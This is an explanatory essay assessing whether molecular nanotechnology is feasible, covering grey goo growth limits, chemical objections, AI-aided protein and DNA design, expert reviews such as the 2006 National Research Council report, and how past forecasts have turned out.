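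A free-living replicator would have none of this help. It would have to find its own carbon, collect its own energy, sort useful molecules from everything else and carry its own instructions. Algae do all of this and can double in less than a day, so such a replicator is physically possible. Drexler warned in 1986 that artificial replicators might outcompete living things and spread out of control, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

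Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assumed that a very simple replicator would contain at least 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. He estimated that if nothing stopped them, such machines could turn all the carbon in living things into copies of themselves in about two hours.

Waste heat would limit how fast the machines could copy themselves. Freitas expected the chemistry to release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram of machine. Once the machines had warmed the Earth's surface to a chosen limit, their total power could not rise further, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. If the limit was 4 °C of warming, the process would take about 20 months.

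He also considered machines that float in the air and use only sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen around them. Carbon dioxide is so thinly spread, and sunlight so weak, that a machine about half a micron wide would take roughly 46 minutes to copy itself. The machines would still block out the sun in two days, ignoring the time needed to spread around the world. They would then shade one another, so their numbers would grow at a steady rate instead of doubling, and using up the carbon in the air would take 72 more days.

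Finney, discussing the paper when it came out, doubted that anyone could build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone. Freitas's own figures give that doubt some support. One of Drexler's designs, a fine-positioning device, is 91 percent those four elements by weight, but a pump is only 37 percent and a gear only 30 percent. Both are more than half silicon by weight, and air contains silicon only as dust.

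### A correction to Freitas's limits

Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that Freitas's figures are not the limits on replicator growth he meant them to be. Most of the weight of his airborne machine is a shield against ultraviolet light, because he followed Drexler in assuming that a single hit would disable a machine. The assumption was cautious for Drexler, who wanted to show that machines could work even if they were fragile. But it lowers the estimate when calculating maximum speed, because a machine that could survive some damage would need less shielding and could copy itself sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the minimum time for replicators to consume the biosphere might be three hours or thirty days, but is "almost surely not three years".

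They are right about the shield. By Freitas's formulas, removing it would cut the time needed to block out the sun from two days to about 11 hours. But waste heat limits how fast the machines could convert the biosphere, and his calculation of it doesn't involve the shield. Machines that released 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram and finished in thirty days would heat the Earth's surface to about 100 °C. To finish in three hours without boiling the water around them, they would have to release at least 250 times less heat per kilogram. Drexler thought losses this low might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve them. The supplement also gives less than three days for blacking out the sky and consuming the biosphere together, whereas Freitas's two days covers only the sky.

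These calculations describe how fast a replicator could grow if somebody had built one that worked. They are not evidence that anybody could.

### The chemical objection

A blogger who writes about chemistry and biology argued in 2023 that grey goo is unlikely because anything a free-living machine could do well, cells already do. The blogger went through the proposed advantages of such machines one at a time. The central argument is roughly this:

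1. A free-living machine has to make its own fuel and building materials from whatever it finds.
2. That takes catalysts which grip particular molecules and change shape to drive difficult reactions, as enzymes do.
3. Such catalysts need water and moderate temperatures, and at that scale they shake too much to position anything exactly.
4. Placing carbon atoms on diamond requires a high vacuum and ingredients reactive enough to destroy any enzyme.
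5. A machine that has to keep taking in material from outside could not maintain the vacuum, at least not cheaply enough to compete with living things.
6. Therefore the machine would need all the equipment of a living cell, and its rigid arms would be a useless addition.

The blogger added further obstacles. Small metal parts corrode quickly, dry parts stick together, and a machine with a diamond shell has no obvious way to remove carbon atoms when it needs to open the shell and divide.

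Readers replied that the argument depends on too many uncertain steps, each needing an expert to check, and that the blogger often ruled out one method as though it were the only one. For example, the blogger assumed that molecules would carry energy around the machine, as they do in cells, but electricity or a turning shaft could carry energy through the wall of a vacuum chamber without leaking. The tools that chemists have simulated for building diamond also do not resemble enzymes. Another reader suggested combining the two kinds of machine, using living cells to gather materials and grow, and dry machines for the few steps that cells cannot do.

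The replies weaken the claim that such machines are impossible, but a designer would still have to solve all of these problems in one tiny machine, and solving one may make another worse. CBN's experiments show that a tool quite unlike an enzyme can place carbon where an operator wants it, but they required a high vacuum and extreme cold. A free-living diamond replicator therefore looks much harder to build than a factory, and nobody has produced a design detailed enough to test.

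Very little of the objection applies to a factory. People can make the reactive ingredients in a separate plant, pump out the chamber with ordinary pumps and pay for the electricity. The blogger judged a machine by whether it could compete with bacteria for food. A factory that wastes a hundred times as much energy as a bacterium may still be worth running if it makes something bacteria cannot.

### What a supervised project would build

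Drexler had come to prefer factories well before this argument. He and Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in 2004 to correct the impression that molecular manufacturing needs free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he said its message was that systems that do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient. He still thought the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators, but said nobody needed them for manufacturing and they were not part of development plans at the time.

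The phrase "do not replicate themselves" applies to the individual machines, since a factory may still make the parts of another factory. Sixty doublings require each generation of equipment to produce a larger one, but no piece of equipment has to operate outdoors or find its own raw materials and energy.

A deliberate, supervised project would therefore need a fixed factory that people supply with purified chemicals, power, cooling and instructions. It would have no reason to make the whole system copy itself from the start, since engineers could buy the computers, pumps and vacuum chamber and use the molecular machines only to make more molecular machines, which nobody sells. They could also stop the growth by cutting off the supplies. Even a plan like Yudkowsky's GPU-burning example would not need free-living replicators, since a factory could make the machines and they would not have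 to reproduce outdoors.

Even with this help, the number of arms cannot start doubling until one molecular arm can make the working parts of another.

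## Starting from proteins and DNA

The route Drexler proposed in 1981, which Yudkowsky and Soares still favour, starts with the machinery of living cells. Engineers would design new proteins, have ribosomes make them, and use those proteins to build stronger and more precise machines. AI has made the design step much easier. A designer can now pick a target molecule and often get a protein that binds to it after testing a few dozen candidates. But nobody has made a protein or DNA device that builds a stiff solid one piece at a time, and diamond would be especially difficult to build this way.

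### What a living cell proves

A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and links amino acids in the order that the strand specifies. The finished chain folds into a shape that depends on that order, so changing the RNA produces a different machine. Drexler noted that the parts of a ribosome, which include more than 50 proteins, assemble themselves in a test tube because their surfaces fit together. The first machines he proposed would therefore not need a robot to assemble them. He also matched ordinary machine parts with molecules found in cells, such as stiff protein tubes for struts, collagen for cables and the rotary motor that turns a bacterium's tail.

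Drexler cited an error rate of about one per 100 billion letters when some cells copy DNA, which is close to what the diamond blocks in *Nanosystems* would need. But a cell checks each new letter against the strand it is copying, and a growing diamond surface has no similar template.

Cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself from stored instructions, in water at ordinary temperatures, but not that it can build machines out of diamond-like solids. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the proteins a ribosome makes can produce other materials, such as bone and wood. In bone, however, the proteins gather calcium and phosphate and guide where the mineral crystallises, while ordinary crystal growth determines where each atom goes.

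Yudkowsky and Soares also think it "almost certainly possible" for genes to produce tiny arms that manipulate individual atoms. They may be right, but this is a prediction about chemistry. No known cell contains such an arm, and the existence of ribosomes doesn't prove that genes could produce one.

### Why evolution might have missed stiff machines

If machines made of stiff solids are possible and useful, one might expect some organism to have evolved them. Drexler replied in 1981 that the same reasoning would make bone a better structural material than graphite composite. Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller explanation:

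1. Every protein began as a copying error in an earlier protein.
2. Weak attractions hold a protein's folds in place, so a small change in the chain often gives a slightly different shape that still works and is occasionally better.
3. In a solid with dense, strong bonds, a small change is much less likely to give anything useful.
4. Evolution also struggles with any device that needs several new parts at once, because each part has to be useful before the others exist.
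5. Therefore evolution would probably have missed stiff molecular machines even if an engineer could build them easily.

They illustrate the fourth step with five genes, each carried by a tenth of a population. Only one organism in 100,000 would have all five, so a device that needed them all would almost never get the chance to spread. A manipulator arm is such a device because part of an arm is useless.

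This is a good answer to anyone who argues that nature would have made stiff machines if they were possible, but it gives no positive reason to think that proteins can make them. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023), by bhauth, a blogger who had argued against grey goo, offers a competing, chemical explanation for why animals lack diamond bones. Calcium and phosphate dissolve in water, and proteins can carry them to where bone is growing. Growing diamond takes highly reactive intermediates, which people make under extreme conditions in large, sealed equipment. If bhauth is right, an engineer working with proteins would face the same chemical obstacle.

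### Bond strength and material strength

Yudkowsky has often put his case more simply, saying that something like static cling holds proteins together, whereas covalent bonds hold diamond together. A physicist objected in 2023 that biology uses covalent bonds throughout. Covalent bonds link the chain of every protein from end to end. The chain stays folded in large part because of hydrogen bonds and the tendency of its oily parts to avoid water, and some proteins, including the keratin in horn, have extra covalent links between parts of the chain.

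Yudkowsky replied that a structure fails at its weakest joints, even if its other bonds are strong. This fairly defends the comparison between flesh and diamond, but it does not explain why bone is weaker than diamond, since the bonds in bone mineral are also strong. For bone, he accepted that irregularities and fault lines matter more than bond strength.

bhauth thought that even this gave diamond too much credit. The strength of a large object depends mostly on how cracks start and spread. Diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, a few hundred times below the strength calculated for a perfect crystal. Carbon fibre does better and costs less, and some spider silk is stronger than steel of the same thickness. One reader answered that a builder who could control structure at very small scales could stop cracks from spreading, as spiders do, and that bond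 strength would then become the limit.

The flaws that weaken a diamond film hardly affect a molecular machine. A gear a few nanometres wide has no room for them, and it needs stiffness more than strength, so diamond's stiffness is a real advantage. But weak bonds are useful too. An enzyme holds its molecules by weak attractions and can easily release the product, while CBN's tools have to break a covalent bond to release their load.

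### The fourth carbon neighbour

Every carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four others. Enzymes routinely bond carbon atoms together, for instance when they build fats, so one reader asked bhauth why an enzyme could not grow diamond by repeatedly removing hydrogen and adding carbon.

bhauth answered that enzymes control such reactions with the help of nearby chemical groups, which stabilise the half-finished molecule. Many of the reactions also pass through a temporary double bond. A carbon atom at a diamond surface may already have three bonds to fixed neighbours. It has only one bond left, so it cannot form a double bond. The remaining options are radicals, which have an unpaired electron, or something equally reactive.

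The reader conceded that this would be "VERY hard to do with enzymes" but suggested some routes. An enzyme might oxidise the surface atom so strongly that it lost its hydrogen and became positively charged, and the charge would attract the next piece of carbon. Or it might remove a hydrogen atom from each of two carbon atoms and join the carbons. Another reader noted that cells already have enzymes capable of strong oxidation. But the diamond blocks more than half the space around the atom, which leaves little room for both the oxidising group and the new carbon.

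Enzymes can make carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Cholesterol contains two such atoms, and the enzyme that closes its rings works through positively charged carbon. But that enzyme surrounds a single flexible molecule, which folds back on itself and supplies the atoms for the new bonds. An enzyme could approach a diamond surface from only one side. CBN's tools use carbon radicals, but in a high vacuum at 4 K, where no protein machine could work.

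Another participant thought the problem hardly mattered, because most applications do not need diamond and people could make it separately for those that do. That may be true of many products, but if diamond has to be made separately, the protein route would not lead to the factory in *Nanosystems*.

### Proteins that grip a target

Drexler argued that designing a new protein should be easier than predicting how a natural one folds. In 1981 chemists could not make such predictions, and many took this to mean that nobody could design a protein either. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, designers would still have 10^600 to choose from. Natural proteins are also barely stable, because evolution does not reward more stability than an organism needs, but a designer can add more. By 1988 Drexler could cite a small designed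 protein that took about 0.95 eV to unfold, compared with 0.17 to 0.39 eV for typical natural proteins of similar size.

He was right in principle, but useful designs took decades. Much of the work since has gone into binders, proteins that stick to a chosen spot on another molecule. The parts of a protein machine come together by binding, so designing binders is a reasonable first test of whether anyone can design such a machine. Before the AI tools arrived, fewer than 1 percent of designed binders worked, and for some targets fewer than 0.01 percent, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*.

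The new tools do far better. *BoltzGen* (November 2025) reported tests on nine targets unlike any protein whose structure was known with something bound to it. Researchers tested at most 15 designs per target and found strong binders for six of the nine. In *ProteoCraft* (2026), 29 of 35 small designed proteins bound PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system, and four of nine designed antibody fragments bound a second target. None of these binders had gone through rounds of laboratory improvement.

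Some targets are still hard to design for. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) reports that nine of 89 designs worked against GM2A, a protein involved in a rare nerve disease, after 30 earlier designs had all failed. Success also depends on the kind of molecule. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used a popular AI tool to design much shorter chains. It found good binders for two targets but none for PD-L1 or its partner, even though the longer *ProteoCraft* chains did so well on PD-L1.

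When the first designs are poor, laboratory results can improve the next ones quickly. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind a target, and received the test results after each round:

| Round | Designs that bound thrombin | Designs that bound myoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 167 (0%) | 20 of 196 (10%) |
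| 2 | 54 of 208 (26%) | 9 of 244 (4%) |
| 3 | 131 of 311 (42%) | 184 of 549 (34%) |

The first thrombin designs failed because the working part of each strand stuck to the end pieces needed for copying it. The dip for myoglobin came from a stricter test, which excluded strands that would stick to almost anything. The agents' software for checking folding had no information about the target, so it could not have replaced the experiments.

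### Proteins that do a job

An enzyme must hold its molecules through each stage of a reaction, release the product and start again. Designers used to work out an ideal arrangement of the few amino acids that catalyze the reaction, then search known proteins for one that could hold them in place. According to *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks*, the resulting enzymes were poor catalysts, and chemists had to improve them by directed evolution, which means mutating the protein at random, keeping the best variants and repeating.

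AI has reduced that work for some reactions. *From Algorithms to Assets*, a 2026 review, describes how Lauko and colleagues checked their designs against every step of a reaction that splits molecules with water. Their best enzyme reached a catalytic efficiency of 2.2 × 10^5 per molar per second, a measure of how fast an enzyme works when its raw material is scarce. The fastest natural enzymes reach 10^8 or more. *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering* reports that another method produced enzymes that break a carbon–carbon bond as efficiently as natural ones, but adds that many AI-generated proteins misfold when made.

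Designed enzymes are still usually worse than natural ones. According to *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* (2026), design works best for enzymes that scientists have already studied in detail. This is a problem for molecular nanotechnology because no known enzyme adds carbon to a diamond surface, so a designer would have no example to start from.

Research on breaking down plastic suggests that solids are a further difficulty. Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Protein engineering*, think their field is entering "a golden age", and cite enzymes that can break down prepared waste PET, the plastic in drinks bottles, almost completely within ten hours. But the highly crystalline parts of PET remain a major challenge, and researchers have a poor understanding of how the enzymes interact with the plastic's surface. Building a solid to a plan would demand much more control than breaking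 one down.

Moving parts are at an earlier stage. In 2022 researchers designed protein rings to turn around protein axles. *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* reports that all 26 ring designs dissolved properly, but only six assembled as expected. This 23 percent success rate matters most when parts can't be tested separately. If a machine needed ten such parts and engineers could test each one separately, they would need about 43 designs on average. If they could test only complete machines, about one in 2.3 million would have ten good parts.

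*Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track*, published in July 2026, describes an artificial protein that walks along DNA. Designers already had hinges, switches and rotors, but according to the paper, motors took longer because they have to coordinate their grip, movement and energy supply. No designed motor yet matches natural ones for speed, efficiency and the number of steps it takes before falling off.

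### DNA as a frame

DNA is easier to design with than protein because its letters pair by simple rules. To make DNA origami, a designer takes a long strand, usually about 7,000 letters, and adds short strands that each bind two distant parts of the long one and pull them together. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings et al., 2026) reports high yields for shapes up to 100 or 150 nanometres across. Yields fall sharply near 500 nanometres as more strands misfold. Joining finished pieces gives structures micrometres across, but each extra stage of joining and purifying loses material.

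A designer can also lengthen selected short strands so that they stick out of the frame, and use them to attach proteins or other molecules at chosen points. This makes DNA a good candidate for the body of a machine whose working parts are proteins. DNA is soft, though chemists have added covalent links between strands, which in one case raised the measured stiffness from 100 to 200 megapascals, still about 5,000 times less than that of diamond.

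### The missing machine

Drexler wrote in 1981 that sceptics would have to maintain one of three things: that nobody could ever design proteins, that complex machines cannot be made of protein, or that protein machines cannot build a second generation of machines. The binder results show that the first claim is false. The second was already known to be false because cells contain complex protein machines, although designers are far from matching them. The dispute is now about whether protein machines can build a stiff second generation.

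A machine that did so would have to:

1. hold a reactive building block without reacting with it or losing it to the surrounding water;
2. bring the block to a chosen site on a stiff solid and bond it only there;
3. let go, pick up another block and move to the next site on command.

Nobody has shown a protein or DNA device doing all three. The nearest result is probably a DNA frame coated with silica, the material glass is made from. Bradford and colleagues report that the coating makes the frame more rigid, and that molecules can still be attached afterwards to strands that stick out of it. A designer can therefore choose the shape of a small, fairly stiff object and where to attach things to it. But the silica forms all over the frame by ordinary chemistry, without control over where each atom goes.

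Some chemists use the word "assembler" for something simpler. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) describes clusters of soap-like molecules that make long chains from ingredients in the surrounding liquid. The clusters do not place anything at a chosen point on a solid. The paper notes that using molecular machines to drive chemical reactions was still practically at the proof-of-concept stage.

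A protein arm might still work despite being soft. The formula √(*kT*/*s*) implies that a solid protein rod 50 nanometres long and 30 across would stray by about 0.07 nanometres at room temperature. It would be more than 0.1 nanometres off along a given line roughly one time in seven. That is far too inaccurate for the error rates in *Nanosystems*, but it could be good enough if the block and the site had matching shapes that guided them together over the last fraction of a nanometre, as enzymes and their targets do.

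Drexler has moved towards this kind of machine. In a talk to a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) proposed "molecular additive manufacturing", in which a device positions building blocks that chemists have made by ordinary methods, instead of single atoms or very small groups. The device could later serve as a platform for more kinds of chemistry. This avoids the fourth-carbon problem at the start, because the first products would not have to be diamond, but getting from the first device to a factory would take more generations of machines.

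In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that AI has removed the obstacle that held up his 1981 route for forty years. He still expects "several additional generations of materials and devices" after protein engineering. He thinks design will be the bottleneck throughout, and that AI will set the pace. The binder results support him where designers have many known structures to learn from. For enzymes and motors, laboratory testing has also set much of the pace, and a machine that builds stiff solids would have even less precedent in nature.

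## What expert reviews and forecasts have concluded

Since 1986, enthusiasts have predicted dates for the arrival of molecular nanotechnology, and most of the dates that have passed were wrong. The organisations that reviewed the proposal between 1995 and 2015 were more careful, and none showed that the technology was either possible or impossible. The nearest thing to an official verdict came in 2006, when a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that Drexler's argument used accepted science, but that nobody could reliably predict how well his machines would work.

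### Two early reviews

In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a study published by the American policy research organisation RAND, RAND analysts Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) set out the possible benefits, the risks and the choices open to governments. They did not offer a definitive road map because they thought the field was too immature for a credible one. In their view, researchers would have to do much more basic and applied work before anyone could judge the long-term ideas realistically. They suggested a careful feasibility assessment, partly so that foreign progress would not take the United States by surprise.

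Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering were more dismissive. Their joint report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), was mostly about other topics, including the health effects of nanoparticles. The Cambridge engineer Ann Dowling chaired the working group, whose members included John Pethica, a pioneer of force microscopy. Open Philanthropy quotes the group as seeing "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed journals, and no interest in them from mainstream scientists or industry.

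This was close to right as a description of the literature. Drexler's 1981 paper had argued by analogy, *Nanosystems* was a book, and experimenters had only just begun to move single silicon atoms by mechanical force. But the group gave the subject only two pages, citing the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Open Philanthropy thought those pages were mainly about the free-moving assemblers proposed in 1986, so it is unclear how far the criticism applies to a nanofactory.

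### The National Research Council's verdict

The US Congress asked the Council, which advises the government on science, to review the National Nanotechnology Initiative and to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, parts move about at random and join where they fit, as the parts of a ribosome do in a test tube. Drexler's machines would instead put each part in place, so the question as Congress worded it did not cover his proposal, but the committee decided to consider it anyway.

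A 23-member committee covered assembly in one chapter of the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), after holding a workshop on the subject in February 2005. The committee's main job was to review a programme that spent about $1.1 billion a year. James Williams of Ohio State University chaired the committee, whose other members included Thomas Theis of IBM's research laboratory, several chemists and company executives, a lawyer and a member of a church in Long Beach.

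The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity, but not for very complex objects. Errors add up with each joining step, as they do in mechanosynthesis, and simple self-assembly cannot correct them. Manufacturers and living cells deal with this problem by restricting how parts can move or by removing defective parts before the next stage. Drexler's machines would restrict how parts move, and the committee accepted that this can greatly reduce errors.

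The committee assessed Drexler's proposal under the heading of "site-specific chemistry". A practical factory would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. Drexler had given technical arguments that machines could eventually achieve all of these, but the committee found the arguments hard to evaluate because researchers had not demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. It wrote that the arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" but concern machines that nobody can yet build. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee therefore did not think the work amounted to a research plan.

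The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the machines could carry out, how often they would make mistakes, how fast they would run, how efficiently they would use energy, or which line of research would be best. It recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that link to the theory and "guide long-term vision". It also suggested picking out a few critical early experiments, and studies that would be useful even if the larger goal was not achieved.

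The committee placed Drexler's work in a tradition of visionary engineering. Its examples were Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who described space travel by rocket in 1903, and the space elevator, a proposed cable from the ground into orbit. The first satellite went up 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. Both ideas rest on accepted physics, so a sound basis in physics is not enough to predict whether or when something will be built.

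The chapter gives one rough timetable, for ordinary chip making. If the size of the smallest feature that factories can print kept halving every five years, it would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. The committee warned that progress would depend on many things it could not predict, and that silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small. Printing patterns at that scale would also be a much smaller achievement than building a machine that makes other machines.

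### How Drexler and the sceptics read it

Supporters were pleased with the chapter. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, a post for the Foresight Institute, Christine called it "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC". She guessed that committee member Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation had played a big role in it, since he also sat on Foresight's board. Several of the workshop's speakers came from Foresight and allied organisations. But the twelve outside experts who commented on the draft included Whitesides, a prominent critic whose opinion the British academies had cited.

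In a blog post reprinted in *Molecular manufacturing* (2010), Drexler called it the most credible study of molecular manufacturing up to then. He stressed that it examined the physical principles and ended with a call for experiments, which some people treated as heresy. He thought the critical problem was "not science, but institutions and focus".

The committee's findings do not support that last claim. How often a machine would make mistakes and which reactions it could perform are scientific questions, and the committee thought theory could not answer them. Its funding advice was also narrower than a call for a large programme, because it recommended funding people who could show results.

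A sceptic can cite the report's passage on what nobody could predict. Open Philanthropy, which took no side on the technical arguments, gave that passage as much weight as a sceptic would and called the report inconclusive on feasibility. It also noted that the committee had identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. The Foresight Institute goes further and says that nobody has suggested any flaws in his analysis. But the committee spent only a few pages on the subject, so it would probably have missed an error in the details of *Nanosystems*, and critics have since disputed some of the book's figures for friction and wasted energy.

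Since 2025, CBN has carried out the kind of experiment the committee wanted. Its counts of successes and failures give error rates for a handful of reactions near absolute zero, but they are little help in estimating how fast a factory would run or how much energy it would use.

### A road map and five interviews

Battelle, a non-profit organisation that manages several US national laboratories, led work with the Foresight Institute on a road map for "productive nanosystems", which they released in December 2007. According to the encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler*, it covered both early methods of building with atomic precision and longer-term prospects for programmable assembly. The road map is useful as a list of possible routes, but it is not independent evidence that any of them would work, because Foresight exists partly to promote the technology.

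Open Philanthropy's 2015 review was independent but brief. The organisation called it a "shallow investigation" and did not try to settle the technical arguments. Its staff relied mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler and Phoenix, who supported the proposal; Jones and Moriarty, who had criticised it; and Adam Marblestone of MIT, who advised Open Philanthropy on science.

All five generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones, the step Drexler's preferred route depends on. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

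The interviewees disagreed about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a version powerful enough to change society might arrive within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three expected it to take longer. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Drexler said he did not expect nanofactories in the next ten years, although a well-organised effort might possibly achieve them.

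### Individual judgements since 2022

Few people have studied the question at length since then. Ben Snodin, who has a relevant PhD, spent the equivalent of about nine months of full-time work on it before publishing *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* in 2022. Snodin described many of its views as very tentative and suggested that two or three people should work on nanotechnology strategy.

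In 2023 a physicist who writes as titotal guessed in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that the technology was at least 60 years away at the rate of research at that time. CBN's results show that research has since sped up, so the estimate should be shorter, but they don't show by how much.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) argued that older, speculative papers still dominated the subject and took too little account of current technology and its limits. It found that the field was at an early stage, with uses mostly in a few specialised areas.

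In *The slow road to digital matter* (Soft Machines, around 2025), Jones saw little progress on the six practical challenges for molecular nanotechnology that he had identified in 2005. He wrote that AI might plausibly speed things up if politics had caused the delay, but that it is not clear AI would help if Drexler had drawn the wrong lessons from biology. This warning applies less to a sealed factory, where an AI could also search for designs unlike Drexler's.

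Damian Allis, a chemist at CBN who had worked on the theory for more than 22 years, reacted very differently to the company's June 2026 papers. Future Timeline (2026) quotes him as saying that only laboratory work could settle the controversy over feasibility, and that researchers had now demonstrated the first instances of what Drexler proposed in 1986. Allis has a stake in the result, but he is right that the basic step has been demonstrated. The dispute was also about whether factories are feasible, and the experiments don't settle that.

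The statistician Cosma Shalizi had been an enthusiast in the 1990s. In a July 2026 update to *Nanotechnology*, a web page he began in 1995, he wrote that molecular technology keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". He noted that even people whom Drexler inspired had ended up working with wetter, messier chemistry. The update came out after CBN's experiments and does not discuss them, but his description still fits most of the field.

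Some AI forecasts now treat molecular nanotechnology as a likely result of advanced AI. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra as expecting it within a year or two after a large population of superhuman AIs starts inventing things. The passage lists it alongside spacecraft that travel near the speed of light and does not describe how to build it. Epoch AI asks forecasters to think harder about what such projects would require.

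Drexler has become more restrained. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that more ordinary uses of AI, such as better robots and automated research, would have broadly similar effects on what people can do, so he thinks advanced nanotechnology matters less than it might seem. He asks readers to treat the article as a "heads-up, not headline news".

### How the old forecasts turned out

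At a 1992 hearing, Senator Al Gore asked Drexler what to expect by 2010. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would move. He then gave his usual estimate, that major applications in fifteen years would not be surprising.

A year later he gave a different date in *Wired*. According to Elon University's archive of old predictions, he expected "remarkable results around 2015", with devices of molecular size and a million supercomputers of the day fitting in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 was about as powerful as a few supercomputers from 1993.

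In 1999 Yudkowsky reported that Drexler had still been giving 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology in 1995. Yudkowsky's own guess was no later than 2010. Boys Who Cried AI, a catalogue of failed predictions, lists another of his 1999 forecasts, which gave a chance of more than 70 percent that the technology would arrive between 2003 and 2015. It adds that he has since called the estimate badly miscalibrated. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (1999), he also predicted that nearly everything Drexler had described would follow within a year of the first assembler, which can't be tested until someone builds one.

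Two forecasts from around 2005 were much further apart. Jones recalls that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" by about 2025. David Berube, an academic who had written about nanotechnology hype, estimated at least 50 years, according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*.

| Year made | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
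|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | Assemblers within ten to fifty years | Open until 2036 |
| 1992 | Drexler | Major applications in about fifteen years | Missed, though Gore's question assumed generous funding |
| 1993 | Drexler | Devices of molecular size around 2015 | Missed |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Molecular nanotechnology by 2010 | Missed |
| Early 2000s | Nanofactory Collaboration | Mechanosynthesis running in parallel by 2023 | Missed |
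| Early 2000s | Nanofactory Collaboration | Nanofactories on sale by 2030 | Open, but very unlikely |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Full molecular nanotechnology by about 2025 | Missed |
| 2005 | Berube | At least 50 years | Right so far |
| 2015 | Drexler | No nanofactory by 2025 without a focused effort | Right |

*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, an online essay on what went wrong, says that in 1986 Drexler predicted assemblers in 30 years. Thirty years was only the middle of the range he gave. The goal is to sell nanofactories by 2030, but CBN's largest carbon pattern so far has 18 atoms.

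Every forecast that was clearly wrong came from someone who wanted the technology or expected it to transform the world, and every one gave a date that was too early. This is a good reason to distrust confident early dates from enthusiasts. It is much weaker evidence about whether the machines are possible, since a forecaster can misjudge the speed of research and still be right about the physics.

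### Too hard, or too little money

Supporters can say the forecasts failed because hardly anyone was paid to do the work, and the funding figures support this. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, reported that Congress had clearly wanted some federal nanotechnology money to go to molecular manufacturing, but that virtually all of it went to more mundane research. The British government's research council provided about £1.5 million for work on mechanosynthesis in 2008. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had an income of $814,135, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194.

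Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is about $15 million a year, or 1 percent of the 2015 budget of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. Official interest had revived a little by August 2015, when Drexler gave the keynote talk at a Department of Energy workshop on the subject.

*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* gives reasons private investors stayed away. They might have had to wait ten or twenty years for a product, and the company that built the first assembler might not profit much from it, because others could use early assemblers to make better ones. The essay argues that building an assembler needed a government effort like the Manhattan Project, and that the United States had lost the ability to run one.

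Jones does not accept that the scientific establishment blocked molecular nanotechnology. He writes that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a career, and that American quarrels did not bind researchers in other countries. If the technology were easy to build, somebody in China would probably have built it by now. This is a strong argument against the view that only politics stood in the way of an easy task, but it does not show what a well-funded team could have done with a difficult one.

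One of the essay's readers, who had a PhD in scanning tunnelling microscopy, described more practical difficulties. Very reactive surfaces get dirty even in an excellent vacuum. Small clumps of atoms can settle into several arrangements, and a tip that tries to pick up one atom may pick up a cluster. This reader thought that assembling structures of more than about 200 atoms one atom at a time was a dead end. Another reader replied that an early blacksmith could have made a similar complaint about iron. The first answered that working on a very hard problem may look the same as working on an impossible one for a long time, and that people may never find out which they were working on.

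Protein design helps separate the two explanations, difficulty and lack of funding. Drexler's 1981 route to molecular nanotechnology began with protein design. Unlike mechanosynthesis, protein research had plenty of money and thousands of scientists because medicine needed it, yet reliable design still took about forty years. Difficulty alone was therefore enough to make the early predicted dates for that route wrong, regardless of what Congress did.

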